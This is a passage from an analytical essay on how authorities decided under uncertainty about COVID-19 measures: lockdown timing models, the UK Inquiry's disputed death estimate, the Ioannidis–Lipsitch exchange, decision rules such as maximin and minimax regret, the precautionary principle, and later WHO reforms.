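The calculation so far assumes that the authority decides once and that nothing changes before it decides. In a growing epidemic, the number of infections after t days is 2^(t/d) times the number at the start, where d is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in three weeks |
|---|---|---|
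| 3 days | 5 times | 128 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| 7 days | 2 times | 8 times |

The three-week figures matter because a newly infected person takes about that long to become critically ill, so officials who watch intensive care wards are seeing the effects of infections from about three weeks earlier. In March 2020 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told the Harvard Gazette that people should worry about the situation four weeks ahead. Wuhan's critical cases had peaked three and a half to four weeks after the city imposed controls, at a level that would have filled every American intensive care bed. Guangzhou acted earlier in its outbreak, and its peak was a hundredth of Wuhan's.

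Waiting to avoid the cost of a lockdown can lead to a longer one, because cases can grow much faster than a lockdown reduces them. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) measured the growth of confirmed cases in England. Until about 20 to 23 March 2020, cases rose by about 21 per cent a day, doubling in less than four days. Growth slowed to about 6 per cent a day after the government advised people to keep apart, and under lockdown cases fell by about 4 per cent a day. At these rates, a week of uncontrolled growth multiplies cases by 3.8, and lockdown takes about 33 days to bring them back down. Arnold and colleagues found that acting a week earlier would have cut England's time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

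Models of other places give similar results. *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (2020) presents a model of Germany in which moving strong measures by five days changes total cases more than threefold. *Impact of Timing of and Adherence to Social Distancing Measures* estimates that starting social distancing a week earlier in New York City would have cut cases by 77 per cent and starting a week later would have raised them more than sixfold.

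These multiples apply only while the virus has plenty of people left to infect and people have not yet changed their behaviour. If infections are steady or falling, delaying the measure by a week loses roughly one week of its benefit.

### When more evidence is worth the wait

More information is worth waiting for if it could change the decision and the expected improvement is greater than the loss while waiting. Suppose an authority thinks each of the two measures has an even chance of working, and that a study would show for certain whether each one works.

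| | Cheap measure (B = 20, C = 1) | Costly measure (B = 20, C = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of adopting it now | 9.5 | 5 |
| Average result if the authority already knew the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of knowing | 0.5 | 5 |
| Largest share of the benefit worth losing by waiting | 5% | 50% |

For the less burdensome measure, knowing the answer only saves the authority from a minor mistake, so waiting makes sense only if it loses less than a twentieth of the benefit. That limit rises to half for the more burdensome measure.

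Real studies leave some uncertainty, which makes waiting less attractive. A result multiplies the odds that a measure works by the probability of that result if the measure works, divided by its probability if it does not. A trial with 80 per cent power fails to find a significant effect 20 per cent of the time if the measure works and 95 per cent of the time if it does not. A non-significant result therefore multiplies the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, which lowers a 50 per cent chance that the measure works to 17 per cent. That is below the threshold for the costly measure but still well above that for the cheap one. The authority would adopt the cheap measure whatever the result, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

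Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived limits of this kind for medical tests. If the probability of disease is low enough, the doctor withholds treatment without testing, and if it is high enough, the doctor treats without testing. A test is worth its risks only between the two limits. The same reasoning gives the range of starting probabilities within which a trial could change an authority's mind:

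| | Cheap measure | Costly measure |
|---|---|---|
| Large trial (80% power) | 0.3% to 19% | 3% to 70% |
| Small trial (21% power) | 1% to 6% | 11% to 38% |

The small trial has the same power as the earlier example with 3,000 people in each arm. It would rarely change a decision about a measure that imposes little burden. If the trial found no effect, a 50 per cent chance that the measure works would fall only to 45 per cent. Critics of the demand for trials therefore have a strong case when a measure imposes little burden and is reasonably likely to work. For a burdensome measure, a large trial is useful across most of the range of starting probabilities, and the defenders of trials have the better argument as long as there is time to run one.

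In the spring of 2020 there was usually not enough time to wait for trial results. Even a trial as fast as RECOVERY took eleven weeks. If infections doubled every seven days, eleven weeks of unchecked growth would multiply them about 2,000 times, so the epidemic would run out of people to infect before the results came in.

An authority can also adopt a measure, study it while it is in force and drop it if the results are poor. A mistake then means only a few weeks of C. This is usually better than waiting if the measure is easy to withdraw and researchers still have a comparison group. It helps less when the harm is immediate or when officials find it hard to reverse the decision, as one member of the IPC Cell feared with respirators.

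### The estimate of 23,000 deaths in England

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by waiting comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions, published in November 2025. Its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

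The model came from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They divided the population of each English health service region by age and simulated how people caught the virus, entered hospital, recovered or died, with care homes treated separately. They adjusted the model until it matched records of deaths, hospital admissions, bed use, test results and antibody surveys. Then they reran the first wave with lockdown at different dates:

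| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The interval for the earlier lockdown implies it would have prevented roughly 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. Knock and colleagues also estimated that lifting lockdown two weeks later would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December. This is far fewer than starting it one week earlier would have prevented, because infections were no longer growing exponentially when lockdown was lifted.

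In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees British official statistics, criticised the summary on two grounds. It objected to "established" and "would have been reduced" because a model depends on assumptions and its results are uncertain. It had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the rerun started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March, such as advice to avoid social contact, a week earlier. The regulator said it was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

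In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He pointed out the more cautious wording in the main report, that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths. He added that Knock and colleagues had not made the scenario in their paper clear, and that the Inquiry had based its overall finding on all the evidence it had heard.

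The wording was easy to correct, but what the figure measures matters more for policy. Under Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, starting only the lockdown a week earlier replaces a week of 6 per cent daily growth with a week of 4 per cent daily decline, which halves daily cases from then on. Starting the voluntary measures a week earlier as well means the week of decline replaces one of 21 per cent daily growth, which leaves only a fifth of the daily cases. The figure of 23,000 therefore estimates the benefit of starting the whole sequence a week earlier, and a mandatory lockdown on 16 March would probably have achieved less. Connah is right that the paper was unclear, which explains why the Inquiry misread the figure, but the Inquiry's reading is still wrong.

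Arnold and colleagues also moved both sets of measures and estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, a reduction of 74 per cent. They consider their estimate of 21,000 fewer hospital deaths more reliable, because care homes had a partly separate epidemic that social distancing would have done less to stop. They cite estimates from two other models of 28,000 and 30,000 fewer deaths across the whole UK.

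Pei, Kandula and Shaman of Columbia University (2020) modelled what would have happened if the United States had started its 15 March measures on 8 March. They found that this would have prevented 54 per cent of reported deaths by 3 May, according to Arnold and colleagues. Their first version put the number of deaths prevented at 35,927, nearly half of them in New York, according to the Miami Herald. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 53,990. *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* estimates that locking down a week earlier in Italy would have avoided about 12,800 deaths, or 44 per cent.

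These models share a method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Each attributes the observed fall in growth to the measures and shifts that fall a week earlier. The result then depends largely on how fast infections were growing. The models give good reason to believe that a week mattered a great deal, but they provide little support for any particular estimate of deaths.

### What people would have done anyway

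People become careful without waiting for governments. In Arnold and colleagues' figures, more than half of the total slowdown in England came before the lockdown took effect. They attribute this to official advice, but news from Italy may have had the same effect. According to the BBC, the Inquiry thought lockdown might have been avoided altogether if voluntary steps had come before 16 March. But Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently brought the number of people each case infected below one.

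Moving the whole sequence a week earlier also means assuming people would have complied as well on 9 March as they did on 16 March. England's first death from COVID-19 was on 5 March, and people may have been less willing to stay at home before the deaths mounted. If so, the models overstate what an earlier start would have achieved. Their figure of 132,800 deaths for a start one week later is probably also too high, because with deaths rising every day, many people would have stayed at home during that extra week whatever the rules were.

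*Estimating time-dependent contact* models three lockdowns on each side of the Irish border. It estimates that starting most of them a week earlier would have substantially reduced hospital admissions, but that starting the second earlier would have had no clear effect in either jurisdiction. People had already been reducing their contacts before the second lockdown began.

### Deaths postponed and deaths prevented

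All these estimates stop in the early summer of 2020. Someone who escaped infection in March could still catch the virus in November, so an earlier lockdown might only have delayed some deaths. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, though they add that earlier autumn measures could have prevented it. The BBC notes that the Inquiry did not claim that the pandemic's total British death toll of 227,000 would have been lower.

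*COVID-19 and Global Economic Growth* (2020) takes this objection furthest. In its simulations from May 2020, starting measures before the virus has spread widely either delays the worst phase or forces the government to keep the measures for longer. The measures work best when infections are growing fastest. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020) also finds that a short intervention can come too early and be followed by a large second peak, but this peak is slower and smaller than the surge that a late intervention allows. Starting a week too late barely lowers the peak at all. Since officials cannot identify the best day in advance, aiming to act early is safer than trying to hit that day exactly.

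Whether postponing an infection prevents a death depends on what improves in the meantime. Knock and colleagues estimate that 1.00 per cent of infected people in England died at the start of the first wave and 0.79 per cent by its end. Even before vaccines, a person infected in the summer instead of March was thus about a fifth less likely to die. When regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, about 8 to 22 per cent of people had been infected, depending on the region, so most people had avoided infection long enough for vaccines to arrive.

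Some of the benefit would still have been lost. Knock and colleagues calculate that immunity from the first wave helped the second lockdown to work. Without it, each case in November would have infected 1.05 others instead of 0.88, and infections would have kept rising. A smaller first wave would therefore have required stricter measures in the autumn. An earlier start probably saved lives on balance only because treatments and vaccines came fairly soon, which nobody could be sure of in March 2020. The estimates of first-wave deaths are best read as an upper limit on lives saved over the whole pandemic, unless the government had also acted earlier in the autumn.

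### Ioannidis and Lipsitch, March 2020

Two epidemiologists argued about whether to wait for data while governments were still deciding how to respond. John Ioannidis of Stanford, who is known for exposing weak research, warned of a "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco" in *A fiasco in the making*, an essay published on the health news site STAT on 17 March (Ioannidis, 2020). He wrote that countries were testing so few people that nobody knew whether they were missing infections by a factor of 3 or 300, which made the official death rate meaningless.

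He made his own estimate from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship on which everyone had been tested and seven of about 700 infected people had died. Adjusting for the passengers' age and allowing for the small numbers, he put the death rate for infected Americans between 0.05 and 1 per cent. At the bottom of that range, the virus would be less deadly than seasonal influenza, and locking down the world might be "totally irrational". He also doubted that the measures worked. School closures might increase children's contact with their grandparents, and slowing the epidemic might only keep hospitals overloaded for longer. He argued that the most valuable information would come from testing random samples of the population at regular intervals.

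Lipsitch (2020), of Harvard, replied on the same site the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He agreed that the data were poor but argued that the missing numbers should not delay the decision. Nobody knew how many people had been infected or what share of them became severely ill. But multiplying the two gives the number of severe cases, and doctors in Wuhan and northern Italy had already seen how large that number could become. He also rejected the hope that the epidemic would fade by itself. If each case infects about two others, infections keep growing until nearly half the population is immune, and no country with widespread testing was anywhere near that level.

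The weakest step in Ioannidis's essay is his assumption about how many people would catch the virus. To illustrate how small the problem might be, he supposed that 1 per cent of Americans caught it and 0.3 per cent of those died, which gives about 10,000 deaths. He had calculated the death rate but gave no reason for the infection rate. If half the population caught the virus instead, his own range of death rates would give between about 80,000 and 1.65 million deaths. Even the lower figure exceeds the 22,000 to 55,000 influenza deaths he cited for that season.

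The action threshold supports Lipsitch on whether to start strict distancing. Suppose that a month of it would do half as much harm if the virus turned out to be mild as it would do good if the virus turned out to be dangerous. Distancing is then justified if the probability of serious danger is above 33 per cent. The probability was well above that, because hospitals were overwhelmed in two countries and the virus would not stop by itself. Ioannidis did not estimate this probability, and he allowed that short lockdowns "may be bearable", thereby conceding that the harm from distancing would be moderate for the first weeks.

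Ioannidis has the stronger argument on how long to continue a lockdown. The harm from one grows with its length, and if C reaches twice B, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. The random surveys he proposed could have changed a decision about whether to continue. They were also cheap, and researchers could run them during a lockdown. Waiting for them before starting one would have been much harder to justify, because at England's rate of growth, infections would have risen fourteenfold during a two-week survey. Lipsitch barely considered the harm from what he recommended. He wrote that there was "no choice" but to use social distancing to gain time, while admitting that he could hardly imagine keeping it up for months or years.

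Both men later stated their positions more precisely. In May, Ioannidis (2020) wrote in *The Totality of the Evidence* that it was reasonable to consider alternatives to locking down whole populations while protecting the people most at risk. In June, Lipsitch (2020) acknowledged in *Good science is good science* that, to his knowledge, Ioannidis had never said that early measures should have been avoided. Lipsitch wanted decisions to reflect both the strength of the evidence and "the relative harms of being wrong in each direction", which is a verbal statement of the action threshold. He also quoted two epidemiologists who had written that no precaution against an infectious agent could be excessive. He thought this position went too far, since it would put the threshold at zero.

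### When people dispute the numbers

The formula is easy to calculate, but people dispute the three numbers it needs. For school closures, B is mostly years of life for older people and C is mostly lost learning for children, and no measurement can determine how many months of school are worth one year of life. In Boston Review's *From Pandemic Facts to Pandemic Policies*, the philosopher of medicine Jonathan Fuller argues more generally that the debate over the pandemic response concerned values as well as facts. A measure can also pass the threshold by a wide margin while much of the harm falls on a small group, such as deaf people in the case of masks.

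The probability is no easier to agree on. Greenhalgh and Martin would have used very different values of p for masks. An official who already prefers one option can also choose the numbers that favour it.

Using ranges instead of single figures can reduce the problem. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices*, a paper from 1977, recommends varying the uncertain figures to see which decisions stay the same and where further research would be useful. Suppose that people's estimates of a cheap measure's benefit (B) range from 5 to 50 units and their estimates of its harm (C) range from 0.5 to 3. The threshold for p, the probability that the measure works, then lies between 1 and 38 per cent. If everyone thinks p is at least 50 per cent, they should all support the measure even though they disagree about B and C. If their estimates of p are around 20 per cent,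 whether they should support it depends on their estimates of B and C, and another trial may not lead them to agree.

If officials published their estimates, others could at least see which number was in dispute. The IPC Cell's minutes record no estimate of how likely respirators were to prevent infections or how many staff would be off work if they failed a fit test, so an outsider cannot tell whether its members doubted the benefit or worried about losing staff. But even published ranges are of little use when nobody can give a defensible probability, as with a virus that has only just appeared.

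## Rules for when the probabilities are unknown

Months into the pandemic, the basic figures were still too uncertain to support a single probability. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari analysed New York's test results without making strong assumptions about untested people. They could conclude only that, by 24 April 2020, the virus had infected between 1.7 and 61.8 per cent of the population and had killed between 0.1 and 4.9 per cent of those infected. Yet epidemiologists and economists kept publishing exact predictions, a practice that Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, calls "incredible certitude".

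Decision theorists have developed rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Some rules need no probabilities and others need only a range, but two rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same facts.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose an authority must choose between taking strict measures now and waiting, but cannot tell how likely a severe epidemic is. The figures below combine losses from deaths, illness, missed schooling and lost income into a single unit, so lower is better.

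| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | 70 | 40 |
| **Wait** | 100 | 0 |

An authority that follows maximin chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Acting loses 70 at worst and waiting loses 100, so the authority acts.

The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the extra loss from choosing the wrong option for the epidemic that occurs. If the epidemic is severe, the loss is 100 from waiting and 70 from acting, so waiting brings a regret of 30. If it is mild, acting brings a regret of 40. An authority following this rule therefore waits.

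Calculating expected value requires a probability, but a range may be enough to choose between acting and waiting. Under the formula for the action threshold, acting is better if the chance of a severe epidemic is above 57 per cent. Acting is therefore better at every estimate from 60 to 90 per cent. A range from 20 to 70 per cent does not settle the choice, because acting is better at the top of the range and worse at the bottom.

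| Rule | Acting | Waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst loss) | 70 | 100 | Act |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 40 | 30 | Wait |
| Expected loss, 20% chance of a severe epidemic | 46 | 20 | Wait |
| Expected loss, 70% chance of a severe epidemic | 61 | 70 | Act |

Under maximin, the authority here ignores the mild column. It would still act if waiting lost only 71 in a severe epidemic, risking a needless loss of 40 in a mild epidemic to reduce the loss in a severe one by 1. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) notes that economists have criticised maximin since Leonard Savage did so in 1951.

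Manski prefers minimax regret because it takes both columns into account, and he restated the case for it in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025). But with two options and two possible epidemics, it leads to the same choice as assuming that each epidemic is equally likely. An authority that uses it for lack of a probability therefore acts as if the probability were 50 per cent, which is implausibly high for a remote danger.

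The rule's result also depends on which options are considered. Suppose someone proposes sealing the borders and confining everyone at home, which would lose 50 in a severe epidemic and 90 in a mild one. The smallest possible loss in a severe epidemic is now 50, so the regret from waiting rises to 50, while the largest regret from the original measures stays at 40. The authority therefore switches from waiting to the original measures, even though it rejects the new proposal. The problem is practical as well as logical, because officials often leave options out, as they did with school rotas.

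Decision theory provides no neutral way to choose between the rules. One modest test is whether a rule is "admissible", meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves that when the data cannot determine a policy's effect, every rule is admissible, however odd. Choosing maximin or minimax regret is therefore partly a judgement about how much a society should give up to avoid its worst outcome.

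None of the rules works if part of the table of outcomes is missing. The Imperial College report of 16 March 2020 helped move Britain and the United States towards lockdown. Manski points out that the modellers recommended suppressing the virus while expressly leaving economic effects aside. They had estimated the losses from infection but few of the losses from suppression.

### Doing different things in different places

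Manski himself proposes that a government apply strict measures in some places and looser ones in others, then shift towards whichever works better. He calls this adaptive diversification and compares it to investing in several kinds of asset.

In the example above, suppose the government takes strict measures in a share *s* of its regions. The regret is 30 × (1 − s) if the epidemic is severe and 40 × s if it is mild. These are equal when *s* is three-sevenths (43 per cent). The largest possible regret is then about 17, compared with 30 for waiting everywhere and 40 for acting everywhere. If the government chooses those regions at random, it also gets a randomised trial.

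The calculation assumes that one region's policy doesn't affect other regions, which is roughly true of a job training scheme but not of measures against a virus. Travellers from the looser regions would keep bringing infections into the stricter ones, so the stricter regions would bear the full burden of their measures but get only part of the benefit. Diversification suits measures with mostly local effects, such as rules for reopening schools in towns far apart. Manski also acknowledges that US states chose their own policies for their own reasons, so comparing them afterwards is much less informative than comparing regions whose policies were assigned at random.

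### Precaution as an exact rule

Advocates of early action in 2020 more often appealed to the precautionary principle than to decision theory. It is unclear whether the principle counts as a rule at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes versions that guide action, versions that set a standard of evidence and versions that only set out a procedure.

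The weak version of the precautionary principle, found in the Rio Declaration, only rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay. An authority could accept it and still wait in the example above if it had another reason.

The strong version of the precautionary principle requires action. Kriebel, Kim and Greenhalgh (2025), in *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, cite the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even before science has fully established the cause. The statement also moves the burden of proof to those who want the activity to continue. Stated exactly, the rule is to reject any option that might do serious harm unless someone has shown that it won't.

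The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rule forbids everything. Waiting might cause a loss of 100, so the authority must not wait. Acting might cause a loss of 40 with no benefit, and if that counts as serious harm, the authority must not act either. Sunstein argued that people think the strong version gives them guidance because they notice some dangers and overlook others. School closures fit his description well, because officials judged them mainly by their effect on infections.

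Kriebel and colleagues reply with the case of DDT, a pesticide that persists in the environment and harms health but also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Critics say precaution would lead to a ban and so to more malaria. Kriebel and colleagues argue that it would lead instead to a broad review of DDT's benefits and risks and a search for other ways to control malaria. That is sensible, but a principle that requires comparing the benefits and risks of every option is no longer the strong version that Sunstein attacked.

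The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a better answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He treats the principle as a template whose user must specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence there must be that it could happen, and what precaution to take in response. The result must be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

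Suppose an authority sets the level of serious harm at a loss of 80 and requires a scientifically plausible account of how that loss could occur. Waiting could lead to a loss of 100, so the precautionary principle calls for a precaution. The strict measures would lead to a loss of at most 70, so the authority can take them without violating the same principle. Sealing the country could lead to a loss of 90, so the principle rules it out. If the authority had set the level at 40, the principle would have forbidden every option, so under Steel's consistency requirement the authority could not have used that version to justify any of them.

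Steel shows that a strong precautionary principle can be coherent. But the decision depends heavily on the level of harm chosen, and someone who already favours closing schools can choose a level that counts deaths from infection and excludes lost education. The principle is most useful where one danger is far larger than the other. Sunstein also accepted precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that officials consider the costs and risks of the precautions.

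Some advocates still defend the strong form for new diseases. In *Due Process for People, Precaution for Pathogens*, Naomi Bar-Yam argues that officials who wait for definitive proof give viruses a presumption of innocence that courts developed to protect people. Viruses have no claim to that presumption, but quarantines and closures restrict people, who are entitled to a reason for them.

### The argument from ruin

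On 26 January 2020, before the WHO had declared an emergency, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Nicholas Taleb published a short note applying precaution to COVID-19, *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. They called for sharp limits on travel while the outbreak was still small. Norman and Bar-Yam study complex systems, and Taleb is a former trader who writes about extreme risks.

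They argued that modern travel lets a new pathogen spread faster than past experience suggests, and that early figures encourage complacency because they tend to be too low, with many cases undetected and deaths still to come. They also distinguished ordinary losses from ruin, from which there is no recovery. If each new pathogen carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, this falls to 37 per cent after 100 outbreaks and 5 per cent after 300. They accepted that humanity would very probably survive any single outbreak, but concluded that it should never get used to taking the risk.

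The arithmetic is correct only if the risk stays the same. If the risk started at 1 per cent and better surveillance and vaccines halved it after every outbreak, the total risk would never exceed about 2 per cent. COVID-19 was also a disaster rather than a case of ruin, because societies recover from a disease that kills about 1 per cent of those infected. The argument therefore supports a general policy towards new pathogens, and such a policy would impose burdens at every false alarm. If one alarm in 50 is real, the world goes through 50 rounds of travel limits to stop one pandemic. That might be a good trade if the limits are short and local, but not if they are long and worldwide.

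Treating ruin as infinitely bad rules out any option with the slightest chance of causing it, including travel limits, which someone could imagine leading to economic collapse and war. The argument needs a minimum standard of plausibility, like Steel's requirement of evidence. The outbreak in Wuhan clearly met such a standard by late January, when the measures under discussion were far cheaper than the lockdowns of March. Norman and colleagues had a much better case on that decision, although they gave little evidence of how well travel limits would work.

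Taleb later disagreed with John Ioannidis over what to conclude from bad forecasts. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo had studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found that the death tolls were fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the total. An average of past epidemics is therefore a poor guide to the next one. Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that governments had based drastic measures on modellers' badly wrong predictions. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* that no single forecast of a fat-tailed quantity can be reliable, and that policy should depend on how bad the extremes could be.

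The two sides agreed that exact forecasts deserved little trust. Taleb and colleagues were right that a failed forecast is not reassuring, because a wide range of possible death tolls is a reason for more caution. Ioannidis and colleagues were equally right to ask people to consider the extremes on every side, including the harm that lockdowns do to health, the economy and society. The 72 epidemics each killed at least 1,000 people, so they show how large a large epidemic can become but not how often a new outbreak turns into one. A government deciding whether to react to a cluster of pneumonia cases needs to know both.

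### What can be undone

The rules so far assume that the authority decides once. In practice it can often change course as it learns more, and economists have a way to value this. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that a planner who may learn more later should be more reluctant to build on wild land than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest, because building on it cannot be undone. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

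Suppose the authority will learn after a month whether the epidemic is severe. If it acts at once and the epidemic is mild, it can lift the measures and lose 10 instead of 40. If it waits and the epidemic is severe, it can act late and lose 90 instead of 100. How probable a severe epidemic must be for acting at once to be the better choice then depends on how far each choice can be reversed.

| Situation | Act first: severe / mild | Wait first: severe / mild | Act first if a severe epidemic is likelier than |
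|---|---|---|---|
| Fast epidemic, measures can be lifted | 70 / 10 | 90 / 0 | 33% |
| Fast epidemic, measures cannot be lifted | 70 / 40 | 90 / 0 | 67% |
| Slow epidemic, measures can be lifted | 70 / 10 | 72 / 0 | 83% |

Being able to lift the measures halves the threshold. But when the epidemic grows slowly, the authority loses very little by waiting for the information, and the threshold is well above the one for a fast epidemic. Option value can therefore count for or against early action. In Arrow and Fisher's example, acting was permanent and waiting kept the choice open. In a fast epidemic, waiting removes options, because a country can contain a hundred infections by tracing contacts but not a hundred thousand. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up to review the world's response, said in its *COVID-19* report (2021) that the countries that responded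 early acted "to buy time" while they learned from Wuhan.

A measure may have permanent effects even if officials can withdraw it. They can reopen a school in a day, but the pupils do not get back the lessons they missed, and a restaurant that went bankrupt stays closed after restrictions end. Advice to wear a cloth mask is almost fully reversible. Buying respirators for a hospital service is also almost fully reversible, because unused stock keeps for years.

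### When temporary measures stay

Officials may also fail to lift a measure that has become unnecessary. In March 2020 the CDC ordered the expulsion of migrants at American land borders, saying this would keep the virus out. In April 2022 it announced that the order was no longer needed, but states that wanted to keep the order went to court and prevented the CDC from ending it. Expulsions continued until May 2023, by which time the order was serving immigration policy.

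Measures can be hard to withdraw, partly because an official who lifts one gets the blame if infections then rise, whereas nobody can identify the child who would have done better had her school reopened a month earlier. People also adapt to a measure, as parents rearrange their work, firms sell tests and screens, and those who found it reassuring feel exposed without it. The fear in Britain's IPC Cell that respirators would be hard to withdraw was realistic, but the cell could have agreed in advance how to withdraw them.

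Entrenchment reduces option value by an amount that can be estimated. If officials have an even chance of leaving the measures in place once an epidemic is clearly mild, the expected loss from acting first in a mild epidemic is 25, halfway between 10 and 40. The probability of a fast epidemic needed to justify acting first then rises from 33 to 56 per cent. A government that reliably ends its temporary measures can therefore justify starting them on weaker evidence than one that does not.

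Barosa and colleagues observe that a policy can also hinder research, because once it is in force, leaders may announce that experts agree on it and that further trials would be unethical. Officials then lose the information that would have led them to end the policy. Barosa and colleagues also expect disagreement to harden when nobody resolves the uncertainty, because experts divide into camps that have little contact with each other.

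### Reversing the bias towards inaction

Some proposals would build precaution into institutions so that it does not depend on the temperament of whoever is in charge. The best known comes from the Independent Panel, chaired by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. It found that the pandemic alert system had a bias "towards inaction", because officials could act only when the weight of evidence required it. The panel wanted them to take precautionary action by default, unless evidence showed that it was unnecessary.

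The panel applied this first to the WHO's declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. The committee advising the WHO met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak qualified. The WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It also thought the WHO could have told governments to assume that the virus spread between people, because respiratory viruses usually do. Instead, the WHO described this as a possibility until Chinese experts confirmed it on 20 January.

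The delay in raising the alarm lasted eight days. Most governments then did little for almost six weeks, until the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The panel called February "a lost month" and concluded that governments had underestimated the threat and thought waiting would be less costly than acting. A lower evidence standard at the WHO would have addressed only the eight-day delay.

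The panel's evidence that early action helped comes from 28 countries, which it selected to include the best, worst and median death rates. The countries that responded early did much better. Many of them also had recent experience of SARS and clear chains of command, so the comparison supports early action but doesn't show how much of the difference was due to acting early.

Its formal recommendation was narrower than its slogan. It called for precaution to govern future declarations "where warranted", as with respiratory infections, and for published criteria and same-day guidance on what countries should do. A strong presumption in favour of precaution suits an alarm, which does little harm and is easy to cancel. Extending that presumption to every measure that might follow would bring back Sunstein's problem, since schools could stay open only if someone proved that closing them was unnecessary.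 The same caution applies to the UK inquiry's rule that guidance should assume all plausible routes of transmission.

Governments adopted part of the recommendation on 1 June 2024, when they amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which the WHO declares international health emergencies. In *No Time to Gamble* (2024), the Independent Panel welcomed a new duty to report clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, and wider freedom for the WHO to inform other countries when the affected country does not cooperate. The WHO still has no right to enter a country and investigate. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but not in the United States, which had rejected them.

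They also added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and here the panel's own evidence is discouraging. A study of the laws of 48 countries found that only eight mentioned the existing alarm, compared with 18 that mentioned a pandemic. Governments may therefore keep waiting for the stronger word. Negotiators had considered an early warning below the level of a full emergency too, but a review committee had cautioned that an intermediate alert would not cure countries' failure to act, according to Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?*

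Critics see the opposite danger. Opinio Juris' *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), a legal commentary, objects that the amended rules contain no test of proportionality. It also criticises the WHO's head for declaring an emergency over mpox in July 2022, after five deaths and against his committee's advice, and for keeping the COVID-19 emergency in force until May 2023. The second criticism has some force, because after more than three years an emergency declaration no longer signals that something has changed. But the commentary also holds that COVID-19 was known early on to have a low average death rate. Modellers estimated an average near 1 per cent for England's first wave. That is a low risk for an individual, but it means a very large number of deaths in a country where half the population may be infected, so a proportionality test would need to consider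 the likely number of infections as well as the death rate.

Kriebel and colleagues want to change how health agencies decide what to advise. Their framework has four parts: acting despite uncertainty when the potential harm is large, examining the burden of proof, considering a wide range of problems and solutions, and involving the public. They turn these into a checklist for agencies, who are to ask whether their methods let them recognise evidence that is limited but good enough for a low-risk measure. Agencies are also to ask whether one option faces a heavier burden of proof than another and whether it should, and whether a relevant discipline or affected community is missing.

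These questions would have helped in 2020. They might have led the IPC Cell to consider more than whether the new variant spread differently. Asking the question about the negative consequences of measures would have brought children's education into the decision on schools.

The framework gives agencies much less help with rejecting or ending a measure. Kriebel and colleagues suggest that opponents of masks should perhaps have had to show that masks did not work. No trial could have done that within a year, so in effect evidence could not have overturned the advice. They describe good decisions as open to revision, but the checklist has no item on when an agency will review a measure or what would lead it to stop. The framework also rests on arguments that its authors have made before. Greenhalgh, one of the three, led the April 2020 appeal for masks, and they declare her role in a funded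 study that uses masks as its example.

### A provisional rule

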